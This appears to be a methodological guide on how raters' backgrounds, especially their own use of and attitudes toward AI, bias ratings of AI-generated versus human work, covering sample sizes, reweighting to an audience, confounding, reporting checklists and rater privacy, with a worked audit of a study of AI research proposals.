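The interaction term estimates how far apart the two groups are, but the researcher has to decide which reaction counts as unbiased. The magazine's "corrected" gap is −0.1 if it treats users as the standard, −0.9 if it treats non-users as the standard, and −0.5 if it uses the average of the two groups. All three choices fit the data equally well, so a paper that reports scores "adjusted for rater bias" should state whose reaction it took as unbiased.

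Eckes's finding that examiners showed no gender bias as a group also depended on outside knowledge. Women's essays scored 0.66 logits higher than men's, a significant difference. He judged the difference genuine because earlier research had found that women write slightly better on average. None of the examiners differed noticeably from the others in how they treated men and women, but that would also be true if they all favoured women equally.

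Detecting a leaning that all the raters on a panel share requires a reference from outside the panel. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate the hatefulness of comments and fixed the comments' scores at values estimated from human ratings. All nine models were more inclined than the median person to call a comment hateful. Analyzing the models' ratings alone could only have shown how the models compared with one another.

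Outside ratings have limits too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges scored student essays. Their scores correlated about equally with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but they differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating each judge against human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such calibration can remove, but not the judge's disagreements with people about particular essays. If the people whose scores are used for calibration share a prejudice, calibration carries it into the judge's scores.

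Randomly assigning labels is a better way to correct for their effect. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people chose GPT-4's version 54.7% of the time when averaged across true and swapped labels, close to the 55.3% without labels. Averaging cancelled most of the labels' influence without requiring any assumption about which readers were fair. It would not correct for readers who recognise AI prose and mark it down regardless of the label.

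Adjusting for severity also leaves differences in taste. Cong and colleagues removed severity from quality estimates from human raters and from a panel of larger AI judges, then compared the two. The correlation was still much higher when the human ratings came from three experts alone (0.69) than when they came from those experts and five online workers (0.41).

The model also can't correct for careless ratings. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of essay marking and estimated that one essay in ten would get a mark at least 5 points away from what it deserved, on a 50-point scale. Most of the error came from inconsistent marking. Adjusting for severity can't reduce that error, but collecting more ratings per essay can.

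### How many raters a comparison needs

Studies that compare raters' backgrounds often have too few raters, and collecting more ratings from each rater does not make up for this.

The reason is clear from how a rater's gap arises. It is the mean of n AI scores minus the mean of n human scores, and noise adds σ²/n to the variance of each mean. Raters' true gaps also differ, with a standard deviation of τ. Averaging over J raters divides the total variance by J, and comparing two groups of that size doubles it. The standard error of the difference between the groups' gaps is therefore

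√[2(τ² + 2σ²/n) / J]

With τ = 0.5, σ = 1, and ten raters per group who each score ten AI and ten human works, the standard error is √[2(0.25 + 0.2) / 10] = 0.30. By the usual approximation, a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.84 points, has an 80% chance of reaching significance, though with so few raters the chance is closer to 75%. That is a very large difference. It would occur, for example, if one group scored AI and human works the same on average and the other scored AI works nearly a full point lower.

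| Raters per group | AI works per rater | Total ratings | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 20 | 800 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 10 | 800 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

(Each rater scores as many human works as AI works.)

Having each of the 20 raters score ten times as many works lowers the detectable difference only from 0.84 to 0.65, and even an infinite number of works would leave it at 0.63. The extra scores give a more precise measurement of each rater but don't add raters to the sample. Doubling the number of raters and halving the works each one scores requires no extra ratings, and it lowers the detectable difference more than doubling the works scored by the original raters.

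A study with these values of τ and σ needs about 45 raters per group to detect a difference of 0.4, and about 180 per group to detect a difference of 0.2. τ is usually unknown, so it is worth estimating from a pilot or from an earlier study that published its individual ratings.

When the groups differ in size, the smaller one limits how precisely the difference between them can be estimated. The magazine's 40 users and ten non-users give a standard error of 0.24, whereas 25 of each would have given 0.19. Adding another 40 users to the original groups would reduce the standard error only to 0.22.

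The formula assumes that the two groups like and dislike the same stories. If non-users particularly dislike some of the AI stories, the result depends partly on which stories the magazine chose. The model then needs a term that lets the effect of background vary by story, and the study needs more stories as well as more raters, though no rater has to read every story.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* finds that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures used in AI evaluation. The Decoder describes a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology on how to divide a fixed number of ratings. Using many items with few raters each is better for finding the majority's verdict, while capturing the range of opinion calls for fewer items with many more raters each.

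### Reweighting the panel to match an audience

The magazine's panel is 80% users, so its overall gap is

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.26

A survey of subscribers shows that only 40% of them use AI for writing. For the subscribers, the expected gap is

0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × (−0.9) = −0.58

The AI stories would go down more than twice as badly with subscribers as with the panel, although nobody's opinion has changed.

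To do this with individual ratings, the magazine weights each rater by their group's share of the audience divided by its share of the panel. Each user gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each non-user gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A non-user therefore counts six times as much as a user, and the ten non-users carry 60% of the total weight. The weighted panel of 50 is only as informative about the gap as an unweighted sample of 25. If one non-user is unusually hostile to AI, the estimate will shift noticeably.

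Reweighting also assumes that non-users on the panel react like non-users among the subscribers, which may be wrong. People who refuse any contact with AI may have turned down an invitation to read AI stories, in which case the true gap is larger than −0.58. Reweighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the panel. The survey and the rating study should ask about AI use in the same words, so that "user" means the same thing in both.

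The audience's makeup is itself an estimate, so it is better to report the gap as a range. If users make up between 30% and 50% of subscribers, the gap is between −0.66 and −0.50. A single figure to two decimal places would imply more precision than the estimate has.

### Choosing the target population

The right population depends on the decision the ratings will inform. For the magazine, it is the subscribers, or perhaps the people it hopes will subscribe. A company testing an AI tutor should weight its raters to match the students who will use it, not the adult population. A general-purpose benchmark has no obvious audience, so it is better to publish each group's gap and let readers apply their own weights.

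For some questions, ratings shouldn't be weighted to match any population. If the magazine wanted to know whether the AI stories are as well written as the human ones, it would need qualified raters who don't know who wrote each story. The proportion of subscribers who don't use AI would be irrelevant, and weighting by it would give a prejudice more influence the more common it was.

The weights can also predict the future gap, but only if people who take up AI start to rate like today's users. On that assumption, the gap would be −0.34 if 70% of subscribers came to use AI. New users may instead go on disliking AI stories as much as they did before. Reweighting to today's audience doesn't require this assumption, because it describes people as they are now.

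### Why the difference is not an effect of using AI

The magazine's raters chose for themselves whether to use AI, as Gai's adopters and non-adopters did. Whatever influenced that choice may also influence how they rate AI stories.

Suppose that only attitude matters. Raters with a favourable attitude toward AI have a gap of zero, and those with an unfavourable attitude have a gap of −1, whether they use it or not. If 90% of users and 10% of non-users have a favourable attitude, the gaps are

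users: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

non-users: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9

These are the magazine's results, even though using AI has no effect on anyone's ratings.

Adding attitude and its interaction with authorship to the model would reduce the coefficient for the interaction between AI use and authorship to about zero. That estimate would be right if people use AI because they already like it. But if using AI made them like it, then use affects ratings through attitude, and controlling for attitude hides a real effect. The data look the same in both cases. In a panel this small, the adjustment would also depend on very few raters, since only four users have an unfavourable attitude and only one non-user has a favourable one.

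Traits that AI use can't change, such as age, are safer to adjust for. Sachdeva and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because raters' politics, religion and gender were also related to their ratings. They found that being Black was only weakly correlated with these traits (below 0.1), so race was unlikely to explain the other differences. This check is easy to run, but it covers only the traits a study has measured.

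Following the same raters over time helps somewhat. If some non-users take up AI during the year, researchers can compare the change in their gaps with the change among people who still don't use it. This removes any constant difference between the two groups. It does not help if people take up AI because their opinion of it has just improved.

Random assignment is more convincing. In the experiment suggested earlier, a random half of a group of non-users get an AI tool before everyone rates the same work. Nobody has to be forced to use it. If half of those offered the tool use it, and the average gap is 0.15 points smaller in the group offered it, then using the tool reduced the gap by an estimated 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 points among those who took it up. The comparison has to include the people who declined the offer, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. The estimate also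 depends on the offer affecting ratings only by getting people to use AI, which would be false if a free subscription made them feel grateful to AI companies.

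## Reporting raters' backgrounds and judging a published study

If the magazine reported only that 50 people had scored 20 stories, with a gap of −0.26, readers could not tell that four fifths of the raters used AI for writing, or that the other fifth reacted very differently. A paragraph and a small table would be enough to report these details.

### What a report should contain

| What to report | What it lets a reader check |
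|---|---|
| Where raters came from, what they earned, and how many in each group dropped out or failed checks | Whether the remaining raters are typical of their group |
| The distribution of AI use, AI knowledge, domain expertise and attitude toward AI, with the wording of the questions | Whether the panel resembles the audience that matters |
| Everything raters read about the study and about who made the works | Whether labels or hints could have changed scores |
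| Guesses about authorship for AI and human works in each group, including "cannot tell" | Whether blinding worked equally well for everyone |
| How researchers assigned works to raters | Whether differences in severity cancel |
| The AI–human gap in each group and the difference between groups, with confidence intervals | How far the main result depends on the panel |
| Which analyses the researchers planned before seeing the scores | Whether a striking result is one of many they tried |

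Dropouts matter because they may not be random. Suppose 20 non-users had accepted the magazine's invitation, and half quit when they saw the AI labels. The ten who stayed would probably be more tolerant of AI, so their gap of −0.9 would understate how non-users react.

The difference between groups needs its own confidence interval, because the groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the groups differ. With the variation assumed in the earlier example, the magazine's 95% intervals overlap, at about −0.6 to 0.4 for users and −1.5 to −0.3 for non-users. The interval for the difference is −1.3 to −0.3, which excludes zero. The difference is estimated more precisely than the overlap suggests because both groups read the same stories.

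If the magazine tested four kinds of background against two scores, style and originality, it would run eight tests. Even if background made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸, if the tests are independent). Readers who see only one significant result therefore need to know that the magazine ran seven other tests.

### What current guidance asks about raters

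In natural language processing, Shimorina and Belz's *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a form for recording the details of experiments in which people assess a language system's output. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the form's questions and notes that researchers can answer most of the form before the study starts, so it can also serve as a plan. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major conferences in the field, requires authors to complete a Responsible NLP checklist, last updated for its October 2024 cycle.

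The other two come from health care. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) proposes the QUEST framework. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The wording of CHART's items below comes from *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a copy of the checklist that researchers completed for their own study.

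| Guidance | Raters | Blinding | Raters' AI use or attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Evaluation Datasheet (2021) | What kind of evaluators they are, their training and their background | What evaluators see | Not in the 20 listed questions |
| Responsible NLP checklist (2024) | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, and "basic demographic and geographic characteristics" | No item | No item |
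| QUEST (2024) | Evaluators should represent the people who will use the AI | Hide the source and document how | Not among its 17 dimensions, which describe the AI's answers |
| CHART (2025) | "the number and characteristics of team members involved in performance evaluation" | Whether evaluators were "blinded to the identity" of the chatbot | Not mentioned in these items |

None of these items specifically covers raters' AI use or their attitude toward AI. The Responsible NLP checklist's question about AI use is about whether the authors used AI assistants in their research, coding or writing. Items on raters' "background" or "characteristics" are broad enough to include AI use, but researchers can also satisfy them with a list of job titles.

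CHART's item on blinding can also give false reassurance. An evaluator may know that every answer came from a chatbot without knowing which of three chatbots wrote it. The researchers can truthfully report that this evaluator was blinded, but a dislike of AI could still lower every score. The items in the table don't cover whether raters correctly guessed the source of an answer.

A completed checklist is mainly an index. In the CHART example, the researchers answered the item about evaluators' characteristics with page numbers, so a reader still has to read those pages to decide whether the description is good enough.

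### How often papers describe their raters

Researchers usually report something about who their raters were, but much less about how they prepared them. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text. The tasks came from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
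|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% |
| Expertise | 86.5% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

The model agreed with a checked set of human answers about as often as the human annotators agreed with each other (79.9% and 79.2%). But the annotators agreed less on some details, including recruitment and expertise, so those two high figures are less certain than they look. The researchers found the papers by searching for words such as "human evaluation", which probably favoured papers that describe their raters well.

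Throughout the period, papers that used people to evaluate AI models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that studies of subjective judgements report raters' relevant background, such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation. Their examples don't include AI use, which may matter more when the work comes from an AI.

The Responsible NLP checklist doesn't seem to have helped much. Reporting improved steadily before the checklist was introduced in 2022 and more slowly afterwards, perhaps because it formalised habits that were already spreading. Since EMNLP 2025, the organisers have published authors' completed checklists with accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced. This may encourage more careful answers, but the audit ends too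 early to show whether it does.

Health-care studies often don't report even whether raters knew the source. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported blinding, 20 reported that raters knew the source, and 80 gave no information, which leaves one unaccounted for. Panels were also small. Studies of AI that supports clinical decisions had a median of two raters, far too few to compare raters with different backgrounds.

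### Auditing a study of AI research proposals

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some of these details but not others, and it shows how much a careful reader can still work out. The study tested whether AI models propose the kind of research that people go on to do. Most of its results come from automated comparisons of more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers published in 2026, so reviewers' backgrounds can't have affected those results. But people also reviewed 96 proposals from six AI models and 96 of the papers, without being told which were which.

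**Recruitment and background.** All 11 reviewers had reviewed research before. They filled in a form about their background and experience, but the researchers don't report how the answers were distributed or give scores by group. When describing the review, they also don't explain how they found the reviewers or whether anyone dropped out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the panel was mostly daily AI users or mostly sceptics.

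Each reviewer saw a title, an abstract and a structured summary. The researchers kept results out of the summaries, but they don't mention removing results from the abstracts. The abstract of one 2026 paper in their collection reports a 4.5-fold speed-up, while an AI proposal on the same problem lists only what its tests will measure. A finished result strongly suggests that a work is a real paper, and it also gives reviewers a good reason to expect the idea to succeed, whatever they think of AI.

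Zhong and colleagues divided the documents into six blocks of 32 and collected two sets of reviews for each block. The 12 sets came from 11 reviewers, so one person must have reviewed two blocks. They put each proposal in a different block from its matching paper, which prevented reviewers from comparing the two directly. They don't say whether each block contained equal numbers of proposals and papers. If it didn't, differences in how severely reviewers scored could have affected the gap between proposals and papers.

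The blocks share no reviewers except the one person who reviewed two of them, so in most cases a statistical model could not tell whether a block scored low because its two reviewers were harsh or because the block was weak. A single reviewer can also change the overall gap a lot. If the blocks were balanced, one reviewer whose gap was 30 points larger than everyone else's would widen the overall gap by 2.5 points, or by 5 points if that person had reviewed two blocks.

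**Blinding.** Reviewers judged 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers to be AI-generated. They could also answer that they couldn't tell, but the results don't include how often they did, so the average blinding index could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.54. Reviewers entered their guesses on the same screen as their scores, which could have made them suspicious of later documents.

Reviewers seem to have relied on more than poor quality to identify proposals as AI-written. The proposals from Llama 4 Scout had the lowest ratings of the six models but were the least often identified as AI (81%). Those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the real papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, yet reviewers identified 88% of them as AI. Reviewers may have recognized the writing style. Si and colleagues rewrote their documents in a uniform style, but Zhong and colleagues don't describe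 doing this.

**Results.** The researchers converted all scores to a 0–100 scale. The last column of the table shows how many points reviewers would have to deduct from each document they believed was AI-generated for that penalty alone to explain the gap. This penalty is the size of the gap divided by 0.474, the difference between the two shares of documents that reviewers judged to be AI-generated.

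| | Papers | AI proposals | Gap | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | −4.3 | 9 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | −8.7 | 18 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | −11.3 | 24 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.6 | 24 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | −20.3 | 43 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | −10.9 | 23 |

The label effect in the poetry experiment was 0.81 points on a 7-point scale, equivalent to 13.5 points on this one. A penalty of that size would explain 6.4 points of each gap, which is more than the entire gap in presentation but would leave about 14 points of the gap in expected success unexplained. Poems with famous authors' names are a rough guide to how experts treat research proposals, so the true penalty could be much smaller or larger.

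Prejudice therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap in expected success. But results in the papers' abstracts are more likely to have raised this score than any other, so the gap doesn't show that the AI's ideas were that much worse.

Zhong and colleagues have firmer grounds for comparing the AI proposals with one another. Proposals that matched a 2026 paper averaged 54.2 for expected success, and those that matched none averaged 46.6. Reviewers identified 86% of each group as AI, so a uniform penalty for seeming AI-written would lower both averages equally, and neither group had results to report. This supports their view that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas, not good ones that people had overlooked. However, the published averages have no confidence intervals, and each is based on 96 reviews.

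Publishing the scores by reviewers' AI use would not have established how much that use affected the scores. With 11 reviewers split six to five, and the same variation as in the magazine example, a study could reliably detect only a difference about as large as the noise in a single score. It would have been more useful to publish the scores by who reviewers believed had written the work, and to report how the gap between those scores varied from reviewer to reviewer.

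### Rewriting a vague limitation

A limitation is useful when it includes the direction of the likely effect, its approximate size, and what it would mean for the conclusion. The sentence "Raters' AI experience may have affected the results" is almost always true, but it doesn't help readers decide whether to trust the main claim.

The magazine has enough data to write this:

> Eighty per cent of our raters used AI for writing every week, compared with 40% of our subscribers. Weekly users scored AI stories 0.1 points lower than human stories, and the other raters scored them 0.9 points lower. Our overall gap of −0.26 therefore probably understates how much less subscribers would like the AI stories. Weighting the raters to match our subscribers' AI use gives a gap of −0.58, so we can't conclude that subscribers would like the two kinds of story about equally.

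Researchers who have no results by background can still use raters' guesses about authorship. Zhong and colleagues could have written:

> We do not report how scores varied with reviewers' use of AI or attitude toward it. Reviewers thought 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers were AI-generated, so a dislike of AI would have widened the gaps in scores, and a preference for AI would have narrowed them. A penalty of 13.5 points for believed AI authorship would explain about 6 points of the 11-point gap in overall rating and 6 points of the 20-point gap in expected success. It could reverse the gap in presentation, so we draw no conclusion about presentation.

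The second version depends on an assumed penalty of 13.5 points, but the assumption is stated, so a reader who thinks it is too high can substitute another figure. If a study collected neither background data nor guesses, the researchers can at least say which kind of rater probably dominated the panel, based on where they recruited, and which way that would shift the result.

### Protecting a small panel

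Detailed background data can identify raters even without their names. Suppose a paper described each of 11 reviewers by research area (four options), career stage (three) and whether they use AI (two). With 24 possible combinations, many reviewers would probably be the only one with theirs. Colleagues could easily recognise, for example, a senior robotics researcher who doesn't use AI.

The risk of identifying raters is higher still when they belong to the research team, as CHART's wording assumes, because their names may be on the paper. Tam and colleagues found that studies of AI for clinicians mostly recruited evaluators from a single institution and described their specialty, position and years of experience in detail. When a study has only two or three evaluators, those details may be enough to identify them.

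Being recognized can harm a rater if the scores are also public. Zhong and colleagues name a 2026 paper that one reviewer gave the lowest possible score for soundness and believed was produced by AI. If readers could identify that reviewer, so could the paper's authors, who might later review the reviewer's own work.

Leaving a small group out of a table doesn't always protect it. Suppose 11 reviewers scored equal numbers of works and had an average gap of −11 points, and the paper reported an average of −8 for the ten who use AI. Anyone could then calculate the gap for the one who doesn't:

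11 × (−11) − 10 × (−8) = −41

If a study reports the average score for a group of two raters, each can use their own score to work out the other's. Merging small groups before calculating averages is therefore safer, as is publishing the distribution of each background variable separately instead of a row for each rater. Researchers can let others reanalyse the individual scores by sharing them under an agreement that forbids attempts to identify raters.

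Researchers should decide how much detail they need before they ask for it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers shouldn't respond to calls for better reporting by collecting sensitive data they don't need. The Responsible NLP checklist has an item on how authors anonymised their data. Researchers who will only compare weekly AI users with everyone else don't need to record raters' employers. Before raters agree to take part, they should also learn how small the panel is and which details the researchers will publish.

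Withholding results for a group of one or two raters loses little information, because readers can learn almost nothing from their average about how other people with the same background would score the work.
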